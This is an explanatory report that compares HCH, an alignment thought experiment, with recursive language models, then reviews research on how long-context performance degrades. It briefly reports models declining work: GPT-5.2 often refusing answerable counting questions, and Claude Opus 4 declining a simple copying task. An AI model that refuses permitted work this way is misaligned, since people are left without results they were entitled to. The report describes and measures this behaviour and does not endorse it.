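# Context windows in recursive language models and bounded thinking time in HCH

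## HCH, recursive language models and the comparison between them

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about a person who answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom has the same help. A recursive language model (RLM) is a working computer system in which a language model answers a question about a text too long for it to read. The model writes code that searches the text and passes pieces of it to further model calls. HCH comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and RLMs come from engineering work on long inputs. Both are trees of workers, or nodes, whose root node receives the original question and returns the final answer. In the usual picture of HCH, each person has only a short time to think, while each model call in an RLM can take in only a limited amount of text.

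### HCH and considered judgment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined HCH in January 2016. He imagined a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So when Hugh asks it a sub-question, he in effect gets the answer of a second Hugh, who can consult a third, and so on without end.

HCH was meant to be a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgment, meaning what they would conclude about a question after all the reflection they could wish for. Anyone who wants a machine to act on human judgment needs such a definition, because "what people would want on reflection" is too vague to use as a program's goal. Christiano thought HCH was the best way he had to make the phrase precise, though he also saw plenty of problems with it. HCH could be approximated by using a prediction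 algorithm to guess what Hugh would say. Such approximations can be no more capable than the algorithm, and Christiano did not know whether they would even match it.

Christiano had worked out a forerunner of the idea in more mathematical detail in *implementing our considered judgment*. Let J be a function that immediately returns an answer to any question. Suppose a person gets a question, a computer and free use of J, and let R[J] be the function that maps each question to the answer this person gives. Since the person can call J as often as they like, R[J] should be at least as good as J. If R[J] = J, further reflection changes nothing, and J counts as the person's considered judgment. If answers may be random, at least one such J always exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem (which guarantees that certain continuous maps leave some point unmoved).

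His chess example shows why we might expect good answers from this. To find out whether White wins from some position, the person asks J about every position that White can reach in one move. If J is right about all of those, the person is right about the original. The person can recognize checkmate without J's help, so correctness spreads backwards from the end of the game to the start, although nobody looks more than one move ahead. The theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists, not that its answers are good. Christiano raised the possibility of a fixed point in which an answer works like a virus, so that whoever receives it from J gives it as their own answer to whatever they were considering.

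### Where the time limit comes from

The 2016 definition sets no limit on how long Hugh may think. In its forerunner the person has a few days, and Christiano believed that the amount of time mattered. He wrote that with only a few seconds per question, his answers would not be reasonable, because a person needs time to process the oracle's replies. A four-year-old with the same oracle would also do badly, because it would not occur to the child to ask how to approach the question.

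The short time limit that people now associate with HCH comes from later work, mainly from Ought, a non-profit that tried to put the idea into practice. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts with a human worker H who has 15 minutes for a short task. It then considers algorithms f(x, n) that solve a task x with at most n calls to H.

With a single call, f(x, n) = H(x), and the algorithm solves only what H can solve in 15 minutes. A chain of workers does better, since each can leave notes for the next. For three workers that gives

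f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

where the innermost worker starts from nothing and the number in each call is how many calls remain. The recursive version instead lets each H put sub-questions to further workers, who may do the same, up to n calls in total. HCH is what this becomes when n has no bound.

In Ought's example, H is asked for 351 × 5,019. H can ask for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, then add the three replies. Each sub-question goes to a separate worker who sees only that question and can break it down further. To keep the total number of calls under n, each worker has a budget of calls and decides how much of it each sub-question may use.

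The arrangement depends on whether H's time keeps running while H waits for sub-answers. Ought assumes that sub-answers arrive instantly, because otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the root's 15 minutes and delegating would have little point. Real helpers take time, and pausing the clock while the same person waits would give that person extra time to think, which breaks the constraint. Ought therefore preferred to pause the clock and have a different worker continue from the written notes.

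Each person in such a tree thinks only briefly, though the total thinking time may be enormous. Structurally, HCH looks more like a vast bureaucracy staffed by copies of one person than like one person thinking for a long time. People who write about HCH sometimes describe it as a way to get the judgment of one person who has thought for thousands of years. They hope that many short stretches of work will add up to that judgment, but the definition of HCH doesn't guarantee it.

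### Recursive language models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can attend to at once, including the instructions, the input, its reasoning and its answer. GPT-5, the 2025 OpenAI model used in most of the experiments on RLMs, has a window of 272,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 words. A sub-call is a question that one node sends to another, which works on it in a fresh context and returns only the answer. Only the question and the answer take up space in the asking node's context.

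*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that keeps a long prompt out of the model's window by storing it as a variable in a running Python session. The root model starts with a short description of the prompt (its length, its opening characters and how to access the rest) and writes code to look at parts of it. That code can launch sub-calls on any slice of the text, including inside a loop, and store the replies as further variables. The run ends when the root model sets a variable holding the final answer, which the system returns. Like an ordinary language model, the system takes in text and returns text, but its input can be far longer than the window. Prime Intellect, an AI company that has made RLMs a major focus of its research, dates the idea to a blog post that Zhang published in October 2025.

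*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a tidier process, in which the root splits a context C into chunks, writes sub-queries, makes a call for each chunk and combines the results. RLMs can work that way, but the root doesn't have to split the text evenly or pass all of it to sub-calls.

The name "recursive language models" is also used for a simpler system, in which a model can only call a fresh copy of itself and return an answer, with no Python session and no prompt held outside the window. Yang, Srebro and Li study this system in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) and call it a recursive model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the longer name for the same system. In this report, "RLM" always means the system of Zhang and colleagues.

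### The correspondence

Put side by side, the two schemes match up like this:

| | HCH with a time limit | Recursive language model |
|---|---|---|
| One node | A person | A model call |
| What each node has little of | Minutes (15 for Ought's worker) | Tokens (272,000 for GPT-5) |
| How a node gets help | A sub-question to a copy | A sub-call with a fresh context window |
| What is too big for one node | A long question | A long prompt |

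In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues used a thousand documents per question, with each answer depending on several of them. An example of this kind of question would be which engineer worked on both the harbour bridge and the dam upriver, when no single document mentions both projects. The documents for each question total between 6 and 11 million tokens, enough to fill GPT-5's window 22 to 40 times.

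In HCH, the person at the root doesn't have time to read all this. She asks one copy who worked on the bridge and another who worked on the dam. Each has a thousand documents, which is still too many, so each divides them among further copies, who divide them again until each reader has only a few pages and reports the names on them. The copies pass the names back up, and the root compares two short lists. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 3,750 words in 15 minutes, so one pass through the documents takes roughly 1,200 to 2,200 readers.

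The root of an RLM would more likely start with a search. A few lines of code find every passage that mentions the bridge or the dam, a loop sends each passage to a sub-call that lists the engineers in it, and a last line of code picks out the name on both lists. This takes much less computation than reading everything, but it misses a document that refers to the bridge only as "the crossing", which Hugh's copies would have caught. An RLM can also send every page to a sub-call, but that takes more computation.

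Parts of the table fit even this small example imperfectly. An average document in the set runs to between 4,500 and 8,250 words, so a person with 15 minutes to read needs help with just one, while a single GPT-5 call has room for 25 or more. In HCH, every helper is a copy of Hugh who can consult further copies, but in the GPT-5 experiments the sub-calls went to GPT-5-mini, a smaller, cheaper and slightly less able model, and by default they could not make sub-calls of their own. Zhang and colleagues also tested deeper trees, with up to three levels below the root.

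In one respect, the forerunner of HCH resembles an RLM more closely than HCH does. In *implementing our considered judgment*, the question is a file of up to one gigabyte on the person's computer, and the person can write programs as well as call J. A gigabyte of plain text is well over a hundred million words, more than anyone could read in a few days. The root model of an RLM is in almost the same position as this person.

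Zhang and colleagues introduce the RLM as a way to use more computation when a model answers, following reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought first. They do not present it as a form of HCH. They compare it with coding agents, retrieval tools and compaction, which replaces the older part of a context with a summary.

The closest earlier statement comes from work on HCH. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described a way to train a model on questions too hard for its human supervisor. The human splits each question into parts, copies of the current model answer the parts, and the model learns to produce the combined answer directly. If all goes well, they wrote, the result approximates a huge team of copies of the human. They noticed that many questions come with a large context, such as a hundred-page design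 document, and proposed letting the human view small parts of it as needed. With luck, the questions could be divided until each depended on a few isolated facts.

That is close to the logic of an RLM, except that the limit is on the human rather than the model. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, the model took in the entire context and the human never saw all of it. Their experiments also give little evidence about whether people can do the splitting, because the contexts were small puzzles, such as a network of 64 points and 128 links, and a hand-written algorithm played the human's part.

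Can limited nodes, whether people with minutes or models with context windows, together reach answers that no single one of them could? The bridge and the dam make an easy case, because the question splits into pieces that a stranger can handle. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook may not split this way. Its reader has usually spent weeks on the earlier chapters and learned habits and concepts that would be hard to write down for someone with 15 minutes. Ought also worried that a large tree could go wrong without anyone in it making a visible mistake, since each worker acts sensibly on what is in front of them and no one sees the whole. For models, Yang, Srebro and Li prove that recursion can overcome the limit of the context window under certain assumptions. But a proof that a suitable division of the work exists would not show that the nodes can find it.

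## What a time limit restricts and what a context window restricts

A fifteen-minute time limit caps how many steps of thought a person can take, while a 272,000-token context window caps how much text a model can process at once.

Adding up a million numbers takes a million additions but very little memory, just the running total and a place in the list. Someone with a perfect memory can check a list of a million names for duplicates in one reading, but someone who can remember only one name at a time has to compare each name with every name after it, which takes about half a trillion comparisons if there are no duplicates. Enough time can make up for a poor memory, provided the list can be reread.

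A language model's context window also limits its thinking time, because the model reasons by writing and everything it writes takes up room in the window. If the window holds K tokens and the question occupies n of them, the model can write at most K − n tokens. With a question of 72,000 tokens, GPT-5 has 200,000 left for its reasoning and its answer. A model call therefore resembles one of Ought's workers, who has to answer after a fixed amount of thinking.

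### What compaction changes

Compaction breaks this link. A model can replace its older text with a summary over and over, so its memory has a limit but its thinking time doesn't. In principle the memory limit still catches up with it. A window of K tokens drawn from a vocabulary of V has V^K possible contents, and a model that always picks the likeliest next token must eventually return to a context it has been in before and go round in a loop. But for V = 100,000 and K = 272,000, V^K has more than 1.3 million digits, so no real run would get that far. (What each kind of limit allows in theory is a question for complexity theory.)

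A model that compacts its context has to predict what it will need later. Zhang and colleagues object that compaction assumes some early details are safe to forget, and they consider it rarely good enough for tasks that draw on details from all over the prompt. The search for a duplicate name is such a task. Any name near the top of the list might appear again at the bottom, so the summary can't safely leave out any name.

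The human counterpart of compaction is Ought's chain of workers, each of whom leaves notes for the next. The chain can go on for years even though nobody in it works for more than 15 minutes. Each worker's time limit also limits the group's memory, because notes are no use if the next worker can't read them in time.

Much of the purpose of Ought's time limit seems to have been to make people pass on information in writing. In a 2018 talk, Ought explained that no hidden state can build up in anyone's head if every workspace goes to a different person for only a short time. Ought treated the person as a fixed rule that turns a written workspace into a next action and remembers nothing in between. It also wanted the visible part of each workspace to have a fixed maximum size. A page of limited size, read by a worker with no memory of earlier work, is very similar to a context window, more so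 than a 15-minute time limit is.

### Ten million tokens for people with 15 minutes

The documents for one question about the bridge and the dam might come to 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, one person would need about 525 hours to read the documents, or 13 working weeks of 40 hours. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need roughly 420 to 710 hours. Trying harder wouldn't change this much, because Brysbaert found no evidence that readers can choose between several speeds, except when scanning a text for particular words.

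Suppose Ought's workers do the job instead. They also have to understand the question and write an answer, so let each of them read for half of the 15 minutes, which is enough for 1,785 words. The documents then need 4,202 workers at the bottom of the tree, the "leaves". If every answer is 100 words long, a worker higher up has time to read 17 of them, and the tree needs three levels above the leaves:

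| Level | Workers | Words each worker reads | Words the level passes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 4,202 | up to 1,785 | 420,200 |
| One level up | 248 | up to 1,700 | 24,800 |
| Two levels up | 15 | up to 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Root | 1 | 1,500 | 100 (the final answer) |

That makes 4,466 people and a little over 1,100 hours of work. The root reads one word for every 5,000 in the documents.

Information is lost at every level. A leaf leaves out details that matter only in combination with a page someone else is reading. For example, a page about the harbour bridge might mention that its engineer arrived "from the works upriver". A leaf told only to list the bridge's engineers would report the name and leave out the remark that would have settled the question. One level up, a worker has 17 short answers but not the pages behind them, so she can't check a doubtful name. If the answers contain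 more names than fit in 100 words, she also has to choose which to pass on without knowing which will matter. Higher up, workers drop hedges such as "probably the engineer, judging by a letter", so the root can't tell doubtful names from certain ones.

Facts that need to be combined also tend to reach the same person only after several rounds of summarizing. If the fact about the bridge and the fact about the dam are held by two leaves picked at random, there is about a 0.4% chance that both leaves report to the same person. In about 93% of cases, the root is the first to receive both facts, after each has passed through three summaries. If each summary independently has a 90% chance of keeping a needed fact, the probability that both facts reach the root is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

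The root can improve on this by asking again. Once she has the names of the bridge's engineers, she can send them down the tree and ask whether any of those people worked on the dam. This takes another 1,100 hours of work, but now the leaves know what to look for. As with the list of names, rereading makes up for a small memory.

### Ten million tokens for model calls

The root of an RLM doesn't have to read the documents, but its window still fills up, because each turn adds the code it wrote and a short description of what the code printed. Zhang and colleagues point out that if each turn adds at most c tokens to a window of K tokens, the root gets at most K/c turns. They don't give a value for c, but if it were 2,000 tokens, for example, GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens would allow 136 turns.

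A cap on the root model's turns is the nearest thing in an RLM to the root's 15 minutes in HCH. It hardly limits how much work the root can start, because each turn can launch any number of sub-calls. A person has to write out her sub-questions, so she might manage 17 in her 15 minutes but certainly not 4,000. An RLM can launch 4,000 sub-calls with a loop of a few lines. Zhang and colleagues see this as a main advantage over systems in which a model has to write out every sub-call, because in those systems the length of the model's output limits how much it can delegate.

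The cap of K/c turns isn't fundamental either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the root's own history could move into a variable, which would let the root go on indefinitely. Like compaction, this would free up the window, but the root could still look up its old turns. Engineers may want a limit anyway. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to work as an RLM on one task, they allowed it 20 turns of at most 4,096 tokens each. This limited its thinking time, and they chose the limit separately from the window.

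With slices of 100,000 tokens, well under half of GPT-5's window, the 10 million tokens need only 100 sub-calls. If each sub-call returns 1,000 tokens, one further call can read all the replies. Any two facts then reach the same call after one summary each, whereas the human tree usually needs three. That call reads about 75,000 words, compared with 1,500 for the human root. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a fact, both facts get through 81% of the time. This assumes that a model reads 100,000 tokens as carefully as a person reads a few pages, but models often become less accurate well before the window is full.

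The same arithmetic is less favorable to a single model that relies on compaction. If it keeps a summary of 10,000 tokens and reserves another 10,000 for writing the next one, it can take in 252,000 new tokens per round and needs 40 rounds. A fact from the first round has to survive 40 summaries, and even if each has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that it reaches the end is only 67%. Doubling the input doubles the number of rounds but deepens a tree by at most one level. One advantage of the chain over the tree is that the model has a summary of its earlier findings when it reads the next stretch.

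### Whether the clock runs while a node waits

The human tree above relies on Ought's assumption that the clock stops while a person waits for answers, so each extra level lets the tree cover 17 times as much text. If the clock keeps running, adding a level still gives the tree more leaves, but everyone has less time. If all levels get equal shares of the 15 minutes and answers are still 100 words long, a tree of any depth can cover at most about 29,000 words, which is less than half a percent of the documents.

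With real people, Ought preferred to hand the task to a new worker after each sub-call rather than stop the clock and let the same person keep thinking while they waited. Anything the first worker didn't write down is then lost, but Ought thought this was probably acceptable as long as workers could leave notes. It also considered having the worker write a simple program to combine the answers and then leave. In that case, the worker never sees the answers, so she can't react if one is surprising.

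An RLM gets most of the benefits of all three. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the root's code stops at each sub-call until the reply comes back, and the root writes nothing in the meantime. A person can't help thinking while she waits, but a model that isn't generating tokens isn't reasoning, so a long wait gives it no extra thought and takes up no space in its window. (It does take real time. Zhang and colleagues found that making the calls one after another slowed their experiments down.)

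When the code finishes, the system calls the root model again with the history so far. This resembles the handover to Ought's replacement worker, except that the notes include all the code from earlier turns and the variables persist. The code can also combine the sub-answers by itself, as the departing worker's program would, but the root can look at the result in its next turn and change its plan.

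### Equal limits and unequal workers

Even if we could convert minutes into tokens, a person with a given time limit and a model with the matching context window would still work differently. People get tired, and they forget the start of a long document while they read the end. A context window keeps every word unchanged until it is removed, although the model may not use them all well. People also bring a lifetime of learning to a question and keep learning as they work on it, often without noticing. Ought gave the example of someone who gives up on a hard puzzle, goes to bed and realizes the answer in the shower the next day. Ought hoped to find out, among other things, whether a group could solve such puzzles if no one in it spent more than 15 minutes on them.

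A model call can draw on its training, but in the systems discussed here that training doesn't change during the run, so anything new has to be in the text. An engineer can therefore save a context and start ten different runs from exactly that point. Ought noted that this is impossible with people. The best it could do was show different workers the same workspace and hope they would think along roughly the same lines.

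The two workers may also differ a lot in how much they get done. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself usually needs much less time.

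METR puts the horizon of an agent running GPT-5 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, about nine times as long as Ought's worker has. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for a later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally, because the test has few very long tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

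These horizons don't transfer directly to the nodes of an RLM. METR's agents use tools over many steps, whereas a sub-call in the default RLM gets one prompt and gives one reply. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the experts who set the human times had little background knowledge of the project. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually.

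Everyday work is also harder for models than METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on those tests greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. According to a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A 12-hour horizon would suggest much higher success rates. But these tasks would still take a person many times longer than 15 minutes, so if an RLM built from such models solves a problem, people with 15 minutes each might not have been able to solve it.

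A 50% success rate is also low for a tree with thousands of nodes. Having several copies vote helps only when failures are random, and many aren't. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, its GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More copies of the same model won't help with the tasks it always fails. HCH has a similar problem because every helper is a copy of Hugh and probably shares his blind spots.

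METR wouldn't count the search through the bridge and dam documents as a long task. It gives the similar example of searching for needles in a haystack of 10 million words, which many people or AI calls could easily split up and do in parallel. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A 15-minute worker who joins such a job late may need more than 15 minutes just to read the notes.

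## Context rot: how much of the window a model can use

GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, but on many tasks its answers get worse long before the window is full. Zhang and colleagues call this context rot, a term from Chroma's report *Context Rot* (2025) by Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber. A model's effective window is the longest input length at which it still does a task well.

Any such length depends on what counts as doing well. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 17 models 13 artificial tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They counted a length as effective if the model's average score there beat the score of Llama 2 7B, a small, weak open model, at 4,000 tokens. The makers of all 17 models claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half of the models passed at that length.

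Almost all of the models had near-perfect scores on the simplest task, "needle in a haystack". In this test, the model must report a number from one sentence, such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", hidden in a long run of unrelated essays. A model may search a text well at a length where it can no longer count things in it, so giving each model a single effective length can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues suspected that an effective window only makes sense for a particular task, and that it is shorter for more complex tasks.

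### How much of the text a task needs

A model asked to find one sentence needs the same single fact whether 8,000 or 800,000 tokens surround it, but other tasks take more work as the text grows.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, OOLONG, in which nearly every line of the input can matter. One input is a long list of questions people have asked, each with a date and a user ID. Every question belongs to one of six types, such as questions about a place or about a number, but the list doesn't show the types. The model might have to name the most common type, or work out whether one type became more frequent after a certain date. Each entry is easy to sort, and the benchmark excludes the few that two weaker models both got wrong. The total work grows about linearly with the number of entries.

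Zhang and colleagues wrote OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 harder queries for this dataset. The answer to each is a list of pairs, which might be every pair of users who have both asked about a place. At about 39 tokens per entry, a list of 32,000 tokens holds around 800 entries, which form about 320,000 pairs. Doubling the list gives four times as many pairs, so the work grows quadratically.

They then ran plain GPT-5, without sub-calls, on all three kinds of task, with inputs from 2¹³ tokens (8,192) to 2²⁰ (about a million). Inputs above 272,000 tokens didn't fit in its window. On inputs that fit, GPT-5 kept finding the needle as the text grew, but its scores on OOLONG fell, and its scores on OOLONG-Pairs fell at even shorter lengths. In their main comparison, GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with only 32,000.

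That 0.1 probably understates how well the model reads. Zhang and colleagues point out that tasks like OOLONG-Pairs can require an answer longer than the context window. A model may therefore understand the input and still fail to write the list. For a query like the one about places, only the number of pairs is quadratic. Sorting the entries takes linear work, and a short program can then list the pairs.

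The results of Bertsch and colleagues show the decline on linear tasks in more detail. These are average scores on the version of OOLONG built from lists of short texts, for six of the models they tested:

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 88 | 82 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 84 | 76 | 61 | 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85 | 78 | 65 | 50 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 48 |
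| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 70 | 57 | 37 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 54 | 47 | 35 | 23 |

If "well" means a score of at least 75, GPT-5's effective window on this task is about 32,000 tokens, or 12% of what it accepts. The effective window of GPT-5-mini, which handles the sub-calls in most of the RLM experiments, is about 16,000 tokens.

Part of the decline comes from how questions with numerical answers are scored. Each unit of error cuts the credit by a quarter, however large the true number is. A model that counts 51 entries instead of 50 gets 75% of the credit, while one that counts 1,020 instead of 1,000 gets 0.3%, even though both are off by 2%. Longer lists have larger counts, so the same relative error earns less credit.

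### The same task in a longer text

A longer OOLONG input also gives the model more work to do, so falling scores don't prove that length itself is the cause. The same is true of Graphwalks, another common test, where a model traces paths through a network that grows with the input. Chroma, which builds search tools for AI applications, tried to keep the task fixed and change only the text around it. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3.

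Most of the experiments were variations on the needle search. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the haystack was either a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham or a set of research papers. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and some only loosely related, and tested them at eight input lengths and eleven positions in the haystack. In short inputs, the better models could find even the loosely related needles. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, and it fell faster for those needles. The question and the needle were the same at every length, so the difficulty of matching them can't explain the decline.

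Accuracy also fell when the input contained near misses, which for the question about the classmate were sentences about advice from a professor or from a classmate in high school. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger with longer inputs. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models were more likely to give a wrong one confidently. In another experiment, all 18 models did better when the haystack's sentences were shuffled than when the essays were intact. Chroma had expected a needle to stand out more in a coherent essay and has no explanation for the result.

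A more practical test used 306 questions about old conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version. In one case the user wanted to know how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes. Both dates were in the history, but Claude Sonnet 4 replied that they weren't. Letting the models reason before they answered helped with both versions, but they still did better with the short one. The test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a model given the full history also has to find the relevant parts. It's still probably the most relevant of the experiments for someone deciding how much text to put in a sub-call.

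The last test asked models to copy out a word such as "apple" up to 10,000 times, with a single "apples" somewhere in the sequence. All the models got worse as the sequence grew. Some Gemini 2.5 Pro outputs switched to unrelated text, and Claude Opus 4 declined the task in 2.89% of attempts, in some cases because it might be reproducing copyrighted material. As on OOLONG, a longer input required more work, though only copying.

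Chroma has a commercial interest in the finding, since developers who believe it will want tools for choosing what goes into a context. But Chroma published its code, and the decline appeared in every model family it tested. It didn't investigate what happens inside the models.

### Length without distraction

Chroma's filler was still text that might distract a model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, removed the distraction step by step. They took short problems and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and a simple exercise in adding up three variables from a list of 50.

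Most of the tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To check that the models could still find the facts, the researchers separately asked them to recite each problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

Next they replaced the essays with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, both models still lost at least 7% on every task, and Llama lost 48% on the sums. When they put the facts after the blanks, right next to the question, the losses shrank but still reached up to 20%. Finally they masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. It could then use exactly the same text as in the short version, but the position numbers of the facts and the question were further apart. Llama's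 score on the sums fell from 97 to 47, and on the mathematics problems from 86 to 67.

Since the masked filler can't distract the model, the distance itself must lower performance. Du and colleagues link this to training, which biases models towards the positions that occur most often in the training data. If that is right, better training could remove this part of context rot.

Larger models were less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right with 30,000 blanks. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. A Claude model seems to have lost 68 of its 82 points on the multiple-choice questions, but the Claude results are hard to trust because the published figures for two quite different tasks are identical, which looks like a copying mistake. The researchers also didn't check whether the closed models could recite the problems, because some of the models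 occasionally refused. The evidence that length alone harms performance is therefore strong for two small models but much weaker for large ones, and it doesn't extend beyond about 30,000 tokens.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant facts from the long input, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only those facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it got with no filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a RULER task that involves answering questions about a set of documents.

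This is already a small tree, in which one node reads the whole input and passes a short extract to a second node. The second node gives better answers because its window is nearly empty. But the method depends on the first node finding everything relevant, and it helps little on a task like OOLONG, where nearly the whole input is relevant and the extract would be almost as long as the original.

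### A model's own mistakes

A node that works for many turns also fills its window with its own earlier output, including its errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as one word after another came up. The models became less accurate on individual turns as the run went on. (This is a separate problem from the way small errors add up over many steps.)

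Either the growing context or the earlier mistakes in it could have caused this, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that context length matters. The models also did worse when the history contained more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse after one with errors.

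Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from how language models learn. A model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes is another mistake. They note that people, by contrast, usually get better at a task with practice.

The effect disappeared in the reasoning models tested. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, so they seem to have worked out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns from the context reduced the effect in models without a thinking mode. Both results come from short contexts, though, since a hundred turns of one word and one number don't fill much of a modern window.

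Sub-calls in an RLM, like new workers in Ought's scheme, start afresh, so the root's earlier mistakes can't affect them unless the root includes those mistakes in the question. The mistakes can still affect the root, because its history stays in its window.

### Running out of room to think

On OOLONG, the main difficulty seems to be counting. Bertsch and colleagues ran a version in which the input states the correct type of every entry, so the model doesn't have to classify anything. The four models they tested scored between 0.8 and 10.9 points higher. The gain didn't consistently grow with input length, though we would expect it to if classification errors had been accumulating. The models still had to find the relevant entries and count them, which a few lines of code can do perfectly.

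Many runs never reached an answer. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used its whole output allowance on reasoning in 64% of cases, although the input filled only a quarter of its window. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of a sample of 2,400 runs. It apparently tried to label every entry before selecting the ones it needed. Three quarters of the sampled runs ended in the middle of a sentence, and about a quarter included debate about whether the task was possible.

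These models run out of room before they finish thinking, like a person whose 15 minutes run out while she is still making notes. This isn't really context rot. A longer input requires more thinking and leaves less room for it, and telling a model to think harder doesn't solve this. Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano did better with high reasoning effort than with low effort on short inputs, but that there was little difference above 64,000 tokens.

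### Progress on searching and on counting

Models have improved most at searching. In 2024 many struggled with the full RULER benchmark at 32,000 tokens, but according to Zhang and colleagues the best models can now reliably solve its needle tasks at more than a million tokens. MRCR, a harder search test, uses a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times, such as asking for a poem on a certain subject. The model has to reproduce a particular reply, for example the second or the fifth. It therefore has to count the similar requests, but most of the conversation is still irrelevant to the answer.

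GPT-5.2 does very well on MRCR but scores far below GPT-5 on OOLONG at every length in the table, mainly because it often refuses to answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. Across all questions, GPT-5 answered 37% correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 17% correctly. Bertsch and colleagues think GPT-5.2 would probably score higher if it attempted more questions, so its low score doesn't show that it is worse at counting. In a tree of nodes, a refusal may even be better than a wrong answer, because the node that asked can detect a refusal and split the question further, but it can't tell a wrong count from a right one.

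Models can also improve on tasks like OOLONG. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 62, compared with 25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It finished its reasoning more often and was right more often when it finished. But its score still fell by about a third between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and at 256,000 it was no better than Claude Sonnet 4, because 45% of its runs ended without an answer.

The pattern also holds for ordinary speech. The second half of OOLONG uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. Models answer questions such as how many times the players rolled dice, and the correct answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65 and GPT-5 scored 59 with one episode, about 55,000 tokens, but they scored 54 and 37 with three. When GPT-5 had to search one episode with a retrieval tool instead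 of reading it all, it scored 16 points lower, so good search isn't a substitute for reading when the relevant details are spread throughout the text.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests and could score much higher on them. But we couldn't infer that from a high score on a search test, as GPT-5.2 illustrates.

### When a smaller node is a better one

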